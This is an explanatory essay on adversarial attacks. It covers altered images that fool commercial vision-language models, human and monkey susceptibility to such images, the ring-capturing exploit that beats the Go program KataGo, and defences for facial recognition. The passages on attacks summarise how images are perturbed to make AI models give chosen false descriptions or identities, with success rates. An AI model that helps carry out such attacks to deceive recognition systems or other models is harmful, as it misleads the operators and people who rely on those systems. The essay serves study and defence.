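The newer model was harder to fool in four of the six comparisons and slightly easier in the other two. With 1,000 pairs, chance could explain most differences of two or three points, but not the large drops from Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3 Flash or from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6. Some new models therefore seem to resist these attacks better than the ones they replaced.

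Part of the improvement may come from how Jia and colleagues tuned their attack. They chose its settings by testing them on the older commercial models in their study, and other settings might have worked better against GPT-5.6 or Opus 5.

Attacks are also improving, and over this period they improved faster. M-Attack-V2's success rate was about 17 percentage points lower against GPT-5.6 than against GPT-5.5. The new attack then raised the success rate against GPT-5.6 by about 30 points, to well above M-Attack-V2's rate against GPT-5.5.

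### What counts as success

A similarity score of 0.5 is a fairly low bar. Yuan and colleagues instructed the scoring model to give between 0.5 and 0.7 when two descriptions share a subject but differ in perspective or leave out details. A description could also score high if it added information that didn't contradict the target, so one that mentioned both the original subject and the target might count as a success. The table shows how their attack's success rate changes as the required score rises.

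| Model | Above 0.3 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.7 | Above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 75.4% | 44.5% | 26.8% | 3.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84.4% | 50.8% | 32.5% | 4.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 76.8% | 58.5% | 12.1% |

The same answers from GPT-5.4 can therefore support a headline figure of 75% or 4%. The strictest column is probably too strict for most purposes, because two accurate descriptions of the same photograph might not score above 0.9. Yuan and colleagues also counted how many of the target's main nouns, up to three, appeared in the model's description. On 100 pairs, GPT-5.4 mentioned at least one of these nouns 73% of the time and all of them 20% of the time.

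The right standard depends on what the attacker wants. A description that only mentions a man in a suit doesn't help an attacker who needs the model to give a particular false name. But if the attacker only wants the model to overlook what a picture shows, the output doesn't need to closely match any target. These scores don't measure how often models overlook what a picture shows.

The size of the allowed changes matters as much as the scoring. Averaged over the same three models, Yuan and colleagues' attack succeeded 60% of the time with changes of up to 16/255, 28% with 8/255 and only 4% with 4/255. In Zhang and colleagues' identity test, every model named the chosen person less than 10% of the time at 4/255 and between 56% and 78% of the time at 16/255. Zhang and colleagues found the noise barely noticeable in some pictures at 8/255 and fairly obvious in others, so a careful user might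 notice many of the stronger attacks.

The white-box attack on DINOv2 needed a budget of only 3/255. Much of the commercial models' resistance to small changes may therefore come from their encoders being secret.

### Whether longer reasoning helps

Many recent models can write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, which makes them much better at mathematics and programming. This extra reasoning might also help a model notice conflicting evidence in a picture.

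Yuan and colleagues compared three models with this mode on and off. Turning it on changed their attack's success rate from 44.5% to 46.1% for GPT-5.4, from 50.8% to 51.0% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 76.8% to 74.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. These differences are small enough to be due to chance.

Wojciech Zaremba and colleagues had reported a slightly larger effect in 2025. They tested o1-v, an early OpenAI reasoning model that accepts images, on Attack-Bard, a set of pictures altered to fool Google's Bard chatbot. *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) reports that the attacks' success rate fell from 46% to 39% at the highest level of reasoning shown. But for many text-only attacks, more reasoning had pushed the success rate towards zero.

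McDonald and colleagues suspected that reasoning can't recover information the encoder has already lost. In one example, the open model LLaVA described an altered photograph of a water bird as an abstract picture of a person swimming. When they asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to choose a label based on this description, it chose "seashore", whether it reasoned briefly or at length. Across the whole set of pictures, longer reasoning didn't help Claude when it used LLaVA's descriptions.

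They therefore tested whether reasoning helps more when the encoder has had adversarial training. They compared ordinary LLaVA with two other versions. One had an encoder with light adversarial training, using a budget of 2/255, and the other was trained against attacks throughout, with a budget of 8/255. Each model chose among 30 labels for each of the 200 Attack-Bard pictures, either immediately or after describing the picture in up to 500 tokens. The table shows the share of pictures each model labelled correctly.

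| Adversarial training | Unaltered, immediate answer | Unaltered, with reasoning | Attacked, immediate answer | Attacked, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5% | 82.0% | 38.0% | 44.5% |
| Light | 61.5% | 71.0% | 56.0% | 65.5% |
| Heavy | 62.0% | 72.5% | 62.0% | 73.0% |

On attacked pictures, reasoning added 6.5 points for the ordinary model and 9.5 and 11 points for the other two. McDonald and colleagues count only the last two gains as statistically significant. But with 200 pictures, the gains amount to 13, 19 and 22 extra correct answers, so the difference between them is weak evidence that robust encoders make reasoning more useful. It is much clearer that the encoder matters more than the reasoning, since heavy adversarial training raised accuracy on attacked pictures by 24 points without any reasoning.

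Size did not make up for an ordinary encoder. In a harder version of the test with 1,000 labels, reasoning raised a 90-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy on attacked pictures from 27.0% to 27.5%, and a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model's from 13.0% to 18.0%.

Better evidence for their idea comes from InternVL 3.5, an open model that its developers trained to reason at length. McDonald and colleagues gave its encoder brief adversarial training, then made the original and retrained models reason for a fixed number of tokens, repeating each test 30 times. With thousands of tokens of reasoning, the retrained model became significantly more accurate on attacked pictures, while the original hardly improved. For a picture of a weevil, a beetle with a long snout, the retrained model's reasoning mentioned the snout 28 times. The original model's reasoning mentioned it four times and concluded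 that it wasn't there, and the model gave the wrong answer.

More robust encoders did not always gain more from longer reasoning, however. Some versions of InternVL resisted attacks better from the start but had lost accuracy on unaltered pictures, and these improved less. McDonald and colleagues suggest that training had already provided most of what reasoning could have added.

They also tried white-box attacks on the three versions of LLaVA. These models don't reason at length, so they gave the models more text to process. The prompt stated the correct answer, for example that a ball was round, and told the model to trust the text over the picture if the two conflicted. The table shows how many PGD steps the attacker needed on average with a very large budget of 64/255.

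| Adversarial training | No statement | Statement given once | Statement repeated five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| Light | 6.7 | 8.0 | 9.2 |
| Heavy | 25.4 | 50.8 | 63.2 |

The statement helped the most robust model far more than the others, which fits the hypothesis. At 16/255, the attacker couldn't break that model within 100 steps even without the statement. But a real user who asks what a picture shows can't supply the correct answer in the prompt. Also, 63 steps of PGD is still very little computation for an attacker who has the model's parameters.

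## Whether people can be fooled in the same way

A person who looks at an adversarial photograph of a cat usually still sees a cat. Researchers often take this as proof that robust recognition is possible, because the human brain seems to manage it. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) compare this to the time before object recognition software worked, when the brain's ability was the main reason to think a machine could recognize objects. They add that if people could be fooled too, developers should perhaps stop trying to make models robust and instead build systems that stay secure even when the model inside them errs.

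Until 2018, nobody had thoroughly tested whether people resist these images. Experiments since then show that people's resistance depends on how long they look, how large the changes are and which network the attacker used to compute them.

### A brief glimpse

Elsayed and colleagues showed photographs to 38 people for 63 or 71 milliseconds each. A rapid series of noise patterns followed each photograph to interrupt further processing, and the participant then chose between two classes, such as "cat" and "dog". The researchers had computed the changes to the photographs on ten networks at once, adding a layer to each network that blurs the picture roughly as the eye does. They set the limit on these changes at 32/255, four times the usual level, so the changes were easy to see.

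Any visible noise might make a picture harder to recognise, so as a control the researchers added the same pattern upside down, which hardly affected networks. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports on what appears to be the same experiment. People made between 4 and 9 percentage points more errors when the pattern was the right way up than when it was upside down.

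Some of that difference may come from the pattern covering useful details. When 50 other people could look at the cats and dogs for as long as they liked, they still made more errors with the pattern the right way up than upside down (13.5% against 8.9%). But Elsayed and colleagues also found an effect that covered details can't explain. They altered pictures of unrelated objects, such as an aeroplane, towards "dog" or "cat" and asked people to choose between those two answers. People chose the class the attack aimed at more often than chance, although the bias was clear only when they answered quickly.

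### Two pictures and no time limit

Veerabadran and colleagues then tested much smaller changes, from 2/255 to 16/255, with no time limit. Each participant saw two altered copies of one photograph side by side. For example, both might show an omelette, one altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". The participant had to say which looked more like a cat or, in other rounds, more like a truck.

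This version of the experiment had 389 participants. At a budget of 2/255, people picked the predicted copy 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A neural network that the researchers had not used to compute the changes picked it 85.3% of the time. The effect on people grew with the budget but stayed small, averaging 5 to 7 percentage points above chance over the four budgets.

The result is good evidence that people are sensitive to some of the same patterns as networks, but it doesn't show that the changes make people misidentify objects. Neither answer was correct, so even a very faint preference could decide the choice. When the researchers showed people single pictures and asked what they showed, people made few errors even at 16/255.

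Other experiments show that the results depend heavily on what people are asked. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found that people can often anticipate which label a machine will give to an image designed to fool it. But someone can guess that a machine would call a pattern of stripes a school bus without mistaking it for one themselves. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, attribute much of the agreement to educated guesses, which people could make from superficial features such as colour and a short list of possible answers. When they controlled for such factors, agreement between people and networks fell almost to chance.

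### Changes computed on robust networks

The largest effects on people come from adversarially trained networks. For *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023), Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo recruited 119 people online and showed them pictures of animals for 200 milliseconds each, with no noise afterwards. Participants chose among nine classes, such as "dog", "frog" and "insect".

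With an ℓ2 budget of 30, changes computed on a robust network stopped people from reporting the original class about 90% of the time. When the attack aimed at a chosen class, people reported that class about 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Changes of the same size computed on an ordinary network had little effect. Results were similar for viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds, so the effect doesn't require a very short glimpse.

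A change of size 30, spread evenly over a 224-by-224-pixel picture, alters each colour value by about 20 brightness levels. That is well above the limits used in most tests of networks, but less than a quarter of the typical distance between two unrelated photographs. Random noise of this size doesn't stop people from recognising the object. Blending in part of a real photograph of the target class, within the same size limit, didn't make people report that class.

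Gaziv and colleagues also made a fairer comparison between people and machines by testing the pictures on a second robust network, with the same design as the one they attacked but trained separately. To cause errors equally often, the changes had to be about twice as large for people as for this network. This gap may still overstate the human advantage, because an attack usually transfers more easily to a network of the same design than to a very different system.

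It is hard to say whether these people were fooled. If an attacker changes a picture of a dog until nearly everyone sees a frog, "frog" may be the right answer. Elsayed and colleagues avoided this problem because people with unlimited time generally still saw the original object in the altered pictures. Gaziv and colleagues' longest viewing time was under a second, which is too short to show what people would see with unlimited time.

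### Pictures that no longer show their label

Bartoldson and colleagues found the same problem when they tested their record-setting CIFAR-10 network. AutoAttack, with a budget of 8/255, made it misclassify 2,629 of 10,000 test photographs. Three members of the team labelled the altered versions of those photographs, then the originals. On average they labelled about 64% of the altered versions correctly, and each did at least 21% worse on them than on the originals.

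The researchers assumed that people would correctly label the other 7,371 altered pictures, which the network had classified correctly. With that assumption, human accuracy is 90.46%, which nearly matches the ceiling in their scaling forecast.

Three people and GPT-4 rated each picture. A picture counted as valid if at least two of the four raters gave its original label, or if one person did so with high confidence. 727 pictures failed this test, meaning that they no longer recognisably showed their original class. For 39% of these invalid pictures, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class. Most of the rest were too ambiguous to identify.

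The benchmark still marks answers against the original labels. A system that classified every altered picture exactly as people do would therefore score about 90%, and a perfect score would require it to give labels that people can't see in the pictures. Removing the 727 invalid pictures changes the scores as follows:

| | All 10,000 pictures | Without the 727 invalid pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson and colleagues' network | 73.7% | 79.5% |
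| People (estimated) | 90.5% | 96.5% |

The scores for people and the network both rise by about six points, so the gap between them stays at about 17 points. Invalid pictures help explain why a score of 100% shouldn't be expected, but not why the network does worse than people.

Three colleagues are a very small sample. Nobody checked the 7,371 pictures that the network got right, and some of those may also have lost their original content, which would lower the human score. Removing only pictures that the network got wrong also automatically raises the network's score.

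The 90% ceiling also applies only to pictures altered to fool this network. Changes that people can ignore are usually enough to fool an ordinary network, but fooling a robust one more often requires changing what the picture shows. Better defences could therefore make invalid pictures more common in future tests.

### Nobody can run a white-box attack on a brain

All the human results above come from transfer attacks. The researchers computed each picture on artificial networks and then showed it to people, because nobody has the brain's parameters or can run backpropagation through it. The pictures in Bartoldson and colleagues' test weren't meant to mislead people, and they warn that their figures don't show how well people would do against an attack designed to fool humans.

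This weakens the case for human robustness considerably, because transfer attacks can make a vulnerable system look safe. The infrared glasses described earlier nearly always fooled the model they were designed for, but rarely fooled models with a different architecture. If researchers could test those other models only by transfer, they might conclude that the models were robust.

Elsayed and colleagues offer two explanations for why their pictures didn't fool people who had enough time to look. The brain has many feedback connections, which the networks in their study lacked, and these may make human vision harder to fool when there is time to use them. Or people may be highly vulnerable to different changes, which an attack on networks without feedback wouldn't find. Their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

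Experiments on monkeys come closer to a direct attack. In *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) recorded from 21 sites in the inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the brain pathway that recognises objects. They trained a network to predict each site's response to pictures, used PGD to find the changes to a picture that should alter the response most, and showed the monkey the altered pictures. They then used the new recordings to improve the network for the next day's attack.

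They compared each response with how much the site's responses normally varied between photographs. By this measure, the neurons were about a tenth as sensitive as units near the output of an ordinary ResNet50, but slightly more sensitive than units in two robust networks. Even an ℓ2 change of 1, which is smaller than the change from turning one black pixel white, had a measurable effect.

The neurons could be more sensitive than measured, because the attack on them used an imperfect copy, while the attacks on the networks were white-box. The effect of the smallest changes grew 2.7 times between the second and sixth days, as the copy improved. Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues later used a similar method to raise activity at chosen sites while leaving neighbouring sites mostly unaffected (*Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*,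 2025). One site produced 54 to 294 spikes per second for ordinary photographs and an average of 514 for altered versions that looked almost the same.

However, a large response at one site doesn't mean that the monkey saw a different object. Recognition depends on many neurons together, and neither experiment tested whether the monkeys misidentified anything. The recordings are still evidence against the idea that human vision is robust because every stage of biological vision ignores small changes.

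People may therefore resist being fooled partly because attackers can't obtain the brain's parameters, much as commercial AI models benefit from keeping their image encoders secret. This does protect people, but making a network more like the brain won't give it the same protection if an attacker can obtain the finished network.

### Whether robust networks classify as people do

Changes computed on robust networks affect people more, which might suggest that these networks have learned to recognise objects the way people do. Reznik and colleagues tested this using pictures designed to make four robust ImageNet classifiers disagree.

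For each picture, the researchers chose two classifiers and gave each a different target class, such as "lion" for one and "garbage truck" for the other. A search program then adjusted the input to an image generator until each classifier confidently assigned the picture to its own target class. The researchers made several pictures for every combination of classifiers and classes and kept the three that produced the most confident disagreement, which gave them 1,008 pictures in total. Sixty people then chose between the two classes, with no time limit, and ten people judged each picture.

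The table shows how often one person's choice matched the classifiers' answers, and how often it matched the majority choice of the other people who saw the same picture.

| Test | Classifiers matched the person | Majority of other people matched the person |
|---|---|---|
| Four classifiers, on pictures designed to split them | 48.6–51.3% | 85.0–86.8% |
| The same, counting only choices people were certain of | 48.0–52.6% | 92.6–93.5% |
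| 17 other robust classifiers, all pictures | 60.7–73.2% | 85.9% |

The first row is partly a result of how the researchers selected the pictures. The two classifiers always disagree on these pictures, so whichever class a person chooses, exactly one classifier matches. The average over the four must therefore be 50%, however well or badly robust networks match people in general.

The selection doesn't force each classifier to score 50%, though. If one classified these pictures as people do, it would match individual choices about 86% of the time, and the other three would average about 38%, assuming they did equally well against one another. In fact, all four scored about the same, so none was much closer to human judgement than the others.

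The selection also makes these pictures a worst case for the classifiers. On pictures designed to split the other three, each classifier agreed with people between 64.6% and 72.0% of the time. The 17 further classifiers, which had no part in making the pictures, give a better idea of how often classifiers and people disagree in general. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while two people who saw the same picture agreed 81.3% of the time.

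That comparison is fairer because nobody designed the pictures to make one participant disagree with another, either. If researchers could target an individual brain, they might find pictures on which that person disagrees with everyone else. The comparison may still exaggerate the usual difference, because the 17 classifiers resemble the four targeted ones and may share some of their errors.

Adversarial training is meant to protect against slight changes to real photographs. These pictures came from a generator and could be far from any photograph, so the results don't show that the training failed at its own task. Among the 17 classifiers, neither size nor robust accuracy was significantly related to how well they matched people.

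In *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, Hoak, Li and McDaniel asked whether networks that resemble human or animal vision are harder to fool. They compared 144 networks on 105 tests, including comparisons with brain recordings and people's choices. They then attacked the networks with AutoAttack, allowing only very small changes to the images so that ordinary networks would not all score zero.

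With perturbations of 0.25/255, a network's average similarity to human behaviour explained about 6% of the variation in robust accuracy, and its average similarity to brain recordings explained about 9%. With perturbations of 1/255, the figures were zero and 3%, and neither was statistically significant. Some individual tests predicted robustness better, especially those measuring whether a network responds to texture as the brain does or recognises objects by shape.

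Hoak and colleagues suggest that developers could make networks more robust by improving their results on those tests. But the robust networks in their study had similar results across the tests, possibly because many had undergone adversarial training. If so, that training may have caused both their robustness and their more human-like handling of texture, and making another network handle texture more like people do wouldn't necessarily make it more robust.

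Hoak and colleagues also had to leave out seven networks whose first layers imitate the brain's primary visual cortex, because hidden gradients prevented AutoAttack from running properly. Earlier researchers had reported that this design improves robustness, but Hoak and colleagues suspect that the earlier tests overestimated it.

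## What today's failures say about future systems

One argument for pessimism about machine vision is that people will always be able to fool these systems, because simple tricks fool them now and researchers have worked on the problem since 2013 without solving it.

Many tricks require little equipment or skill. A printed photograph still unlocks many phones, although making the turtle that a classifier mistook for a rifle took a 3D printer, the classifier's parameters and a good deal of skill. The problem persists, but researchers have made progress. On RobustBench, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rises from 44.0% for a 2017 network to 73.7% for a 2024 one.

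The conclusion goes much further than these facts allow. A long run of successful attacks is good evidence about next year but weak evidence about the distant future. Laplace's rule of succession, an old formula for predicting from an unbroken record, gives a rough idea of the difference. If something has happened in each of the last $n$ years, and a forecaster knows nothing else about it, the chance that it will happen in every one of the next $m$ years is

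$$\frac{n+1}{n+m+1}.$$

Attacks have succeeded for thirteen years. By Laplace's rule of succession, there is a 93% chance that they will work next year, a 52% chance that they will work in each of the next 13 years, and a 12% chance that they will work in each of the next hundred. These numbers shouldn't be taken literally, because the rule ignores what researchers know about why attacks work. But the track record alone is clearly not enough to support the claim that attacks will always work.

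Researchers who come close to the pessimistic argument make a weaker claim. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) failed to make programs that play the board game Go resist designed attacks. They warn that if this can't be done in Go, robustness in open-ended real-world applications "will likely be even more challenging". Their warning is about difficulty, and they say that robust Go programs may be possible. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, also reports "one positive signal", that any fixed attack was quick and easy to stop.

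Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, reject the opposite argument, that systems will become secure as they keep getting more accurate. They write that work such as scaling up models "would naturally lead to robustness" if gains in average performance carried over to the worst case.

### Three claims about the future

"They will always be fooled" could mean any of the following:

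- A particular trick will keep working, such as CV Dazzle or one design of printed glasses.
- A class of attack will keep working, such as face patterns computed with a network's gradient.
- Some input that fools the system will always exist, whether or not anyone can find it.

If a particular trick still works in 2040, its class of attack still works and a fooling input exists. But a class of attack can keep working after every known example has failed, and a fooling input can exist even if nobody could find it in a lifetime of searching. CV Dazzle has lost most of its effect, but researchers still designed new make-up that worked against one recogniser in 2021. That result doesn't show that every future recogniser will have such a weakness.

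Researchers can find out whether a trick lasts by trying it on new systems. Testing a class of attack is harder, because someone has to design a fresh attack for each new system and record how much effort it took. If that effort stayed about the same through ten years of serious work on defences, that would be good evidence that the class will last. Proving that a fooling input will always exist requires a theorem whose assumptions hold for the system in question. The best-known impossibility theorem for image classifiers assumes that images are more spread out than photographs seem to be. Nobody can run a white-box attack on a brain, so human vision doesn't show whether a system without fooling inputs is possible.

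### How a bad player beat a superhuman Go program

Go is a good test of both arguments because the best programs have been far stronger than people for years and wins are easy to count. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19, and try to surround territory. A player captures a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it.

KataGo is the strongest Go program that anyone can download. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search then tries possible continuations. It learned mainly by playing against itself. The amount of search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions KataGo examines before each move. Tseng and colleagues put the threshold for superhuman play at 64 visits for the December 2023 version.

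The claim that a winning strategy against a Go program always exists is almost trivially true. The usual scoring prevents ties, so one colour can always win with perfect play, and even a perfect program would lose to a perfect opponent when playing the other colour. Real programs are also far from perfect. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) separates superhuman from perfect play in Connect Four and Chomp, where an exact solver can check every move. No such solver exists for full-sized Go.

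A more useful question is how much an opponent can gain by exploiting a program's weaknesses. Game theorists call this its exploitability:

$$\text{exploitability}(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} u(\pi', \pi) - v$$

Here $u(\pi', \pi)$ is the average result that an opponent $\pi'$ gets against the program $\pi$, and $v$ is the result the opponent would get if both sides played perfectly. Like worst-case error in vision, exploitability is too hard to compute exactly, so researchers train the best attacker they can and use its results as a lower bound on the program's exploitability.

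Wang and colleagues trained their attacker on games against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker could use KataGo's network to evaluate any position but couldn't read its parameters. It first learned a trick that worked when KataGo played without search. KataGo would pass as if the game were over while a few enemy stones remained in its territory. Under the computer rules in use, that territory didn't count, and KataGo lost 99.9% of the games. After the researchers stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result, the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

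A new attacker trained against the repaired version of KataGo found a different weakness. It lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones around a smaller enemy group, then captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture. This "cyclic" attack won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo with 4,096 visits per move. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used 10 million visits, which takes more than an hour per move on a good home computer.

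Human amateurs easily beat the attacker at Go. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick from its games and used it without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and even won after giving the bot a head start of nine stones.

By contrast, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, needed a head start to beat KataGo by playing well. He won a three-game match 2–1 in July 2026 after starting each game with a two-stone advantage, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). He had said beforehand that "humans simply cannot beat AI in an even game", Son reports in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*. The two results involve different versions of KataGo, so the gap between conceding nine stones and receiving two isn't a precise measure of how much the trick helps. But they do show that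 a program's ordinary strength is a poor guide to its worst case.

KataGo's creator, David Wu, gives a partial explanation in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. He describes a rule of thumb for judging whether an empty point inside a group helps keep the group alive. The rule works for ordinary groups but can fail for one that loops back on itself. Such loops are very rare in KataGo's training games, so the network misjudges them by applying what it learned from ordinary groups. People can make the same mistake, but they usually learn the exception after a few examples.

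### What the defences achieved

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started a small share of its training games from positions with rings in them. Tseng and colleagues later attacked the resulting networks and tried two defences of their own. The first was nine rounds of alternately training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The second replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board in small neighbourhoods, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

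The table shows how often a new or retrained attacker beat each defended program. The first two results come from Wang and colleagues and the rest from Tseng and colleagues.

| Defence | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Rule against early passing | 4,096 | 95.7% |
| Training on ring positions, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| Training on ring positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
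| Training on more ring positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer network | 65,536 | 78% |

All of these attackers won with some version of the ring. The defences had worked well against the attacks they were built to stop. After the nine rounds, for example, KataGo lost only a few percent of its games to the earlier attackers. For a human player, the new rings are hardly different from the old ones and no harder to defend against. KataGo had evidently learned to handle particular rings without learning how to handle rings in general.

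The defences did make attacks harder. A newly trained attacker beat the nine-round version in 81% of games at 512 visits, using less than 5% of the computation used to train its target. But at 4,096 visits it won only 4%, and further training didn't help, whereas the original attack had carried over easily to deeper search. Training against ring positions also exposed the network to only one kind of mistake. Against the December 2023 version, another attacker won 91% of games at 512 visits with an unrelated trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason.

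Particular tricks in Go were easy to stop, but the class of attack survived every defence tested up to mid-2024. This record doesn't suggest that the weakness is permanent, because it doesn't show sustained effort failing to make progress. The developers devoted no more than a few tenths of a percent of KataGo's training games to the problem. In the nine-round experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them, which limited how many attacks KataGo could learn from. Tseng and colleagues think that generating varied attacks faster might lead to a full defence. Wang and colleagues found that attackers needed more computation to gain each point of win rate against a defended network, and consider it plausible that much more training of this kind could make exploiting KataGo require too much computation to be practical.

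More recent results don't settle the matter. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that mixes convolutional and transformer layers. In 720 games that began with a ring already on the board, the cyclic attacker succeeded 23.9% of the time against this network and 70.4% against a purely convolutional one. But the test used Wang and colleagues' original attacker without retraining it. Tseng and colleagues' transformer lost 2.5% of games to that attacker when searching with 512 visits, and 78% to a retrained one even though it searched far more. The 2025 result is therefore good evidence that the old attack works less well on the mixed design, and only weak evidence about new versions of the attack.

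AI Sensei, a Go analysis service, reports that KataGo now has a stronger network based on transformers. The network's strength in ordinary games doesn't show whether a newly trained attacker could beat it. In the podcast interview adapted by Go Magic, Wu said that KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong, but that the underlying problem is "still unsolved". He expects some unusual combination of a large ring and other complications will still defeat it.

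### Why skill didn't bring security

KataGo plays Go at a superhuman level but was still exploitable, so superhuman skill doesn't guarantee security. Go should have been an easy case for the argument that better performance brings security. KataGo trained through self-play, always against an opponent trying to beat it, and in theory an idealised version of this training converges on a strategy that nobody can exploit. Unlike the image model of Tsipras and colleagues, Go also has no built-in conflict between playing well and resisting attack.

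Some results suggest that systems become harder to fool as they become more skilled. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) studies Solly, a program that learned the bluffing game Liar's Poker through self-play. The researchers trained separate programs to exploit frozen versions of Solly. These programs earned about 1.0 units per round against an early version but only about 0.25 against more experienced ones. Solly became harder to exploit without any special defence. However, the exploiters used small networks, and larger ones might have earned more.

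*Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (Howe, Zając and colleagues, 2024) found a much less reliable benefit from size in language models that classify text. Larger undefended models tended to be harder to fool, but chance differences in training could outweigh a doubling in size and sometimes a tenfold increase. The researchers suggest that training can produce many models that do equally well on ordinary text, only some of which resist attacks. If so, a developer who selects models by accuracy alone cannot tell whether the chosen model resists attacks.

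As in vision, size helped more once the models trained on attacked examples. For example, training against random strings of text gave larger models some protection from a stronger, gradient-based attack, but small models gained much less.

Tseng and colleagues' warning about other applications is less convincing than their results in Go. They argue that Go favours the defender because the rules are fixed and the attacker can only make legal moves. But a Go attacker also has advantages that many other attackers lack. It can practise privately on a copy of its target, it has more than a hundred moves in which to set a trap, and nobody steps in when it plays absurdly. A bank's face check, by contrast, can end the session after one suspicious picture. Image attacks are hard to stop for other reasons, and the Go results don't show whether Go programs or image systems are harder to defend overall.

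### Fallible, useful and harmful

Showing that a system can be fooled doesn't show that it fails at its job. Suppose that cameras look for 10,000 people on a watchlist and recognise 90% of those who do nothing to hide. Now 1% of the people on the list start using a trick that defeats recognition half the time (all these numbers are invented). The share recognised becomes

$$0.99 \times 0.90 + 0.01 \times 0.5 \times 0.90 = 89.55\%.$$

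The cameras now recognise 8,955 people instead of 9,000, so the system works almost as well as before. A video of someone walking past unrecognised might still persuade viewers that it is useless.

A facial recognition system that can be fooled is still almost as dangerous to the people it watches as one that can't. If the watchlist consists of protesters, the trick doesn't protect the 9,900 who don't use it. The system can also harm people when nobody is trying to fool it. None of the documented wrongful arrests in the United States involved a picture designed to cause a false match.

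The 89.55% can also mislead in the other direction, by overstating success when the people the operator most wants to find are also the most likely to hide. Suppose the operator mainly wants to find 20 violent fugitives on the list, and all 20 use the trick. The cameras would find about 9 of them instead of 18, but the overall rate would hardly change.

A lock is different again because one success can be enough. If the same 100 people use a trick with the same 50% success rate to impersonate an employee at the door of a vault, about 50 will get in on their first attempt, and the first to enter can empty the vault. The table shows the chance of at least one success, assuming the attempts are independent.

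| Chance per attempt | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 97% | almost 100% |
| 1% | 1% | 5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.05% | 1% |

The same vulnerability can be minor in one system and serious in another. A trick that fails 99% of the time would barely affect a watchlist, but it will probably open a door that allows 100 attempts.

### When both sides adapt

The 1% in the watchlist example could rise, because once someone has worked out an attack, other people can often copy it. After Wang and colleagues published theirs, other players used rings to beat several top Go programs. If 30% of the people on the watchlist used a trick that worked 90% of the time, the cameras would recognise only about 66% of the list.

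But a popular trick gives defenders plenty of examples to train on, and in Go, an attack that didn't adapt was easy to stop. A trick that thousands of people use may therefore stop working sooner than one that a single fraudster keeps secret.

Defenders can also change the task instead of the network. Limiting an attacker to three attempts reduces the 63% in the table to about 3%. Keeping the network private and restricting queries can help too. When Wang and colleagues tried their attacker on two Go programs it hadn't trained against, it won only 6.1% and 3.5% of games. But human players who understood the ring strategy still beat both programs.

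Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that record what an attacker has tried and update the program while they are still learning. Someone who submits thousands of slightly different pictures of one face doesn't behave like an ordinary customer, so a bank could block them without knowing what is wrong with any single picture. A depth sensor forces an attacker to produce a three-dimensional fake instead of a photograph. A human guard may notice that the face on the screen looks nothing like the person it supposedly matches.

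All of these measures have drawbacks. Strict limits lock out honest users, sensors add to the price of every device, and people are poor at spotting morphs. Attackers can also design for the added checks, as Cao and colleagues did when they used coloured light to get a printed photograph past a spoof detector. But the attacker then has to defeat all of the measures at once, under conditions the defender chooses. Even if some inputs will always fool the network, attacking the whole system could still come to take more money and effort than what it protects is worth.

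These options are easier to use at a door than on a street. Someone who wants to get into a building has to stand where the operator says, face the sensor and accept a limit on attempts. A passer-by who wants to avoid recognition doesn't have to cooperate, and the operator of a street camera can't ask them to take off their glasses and try again.
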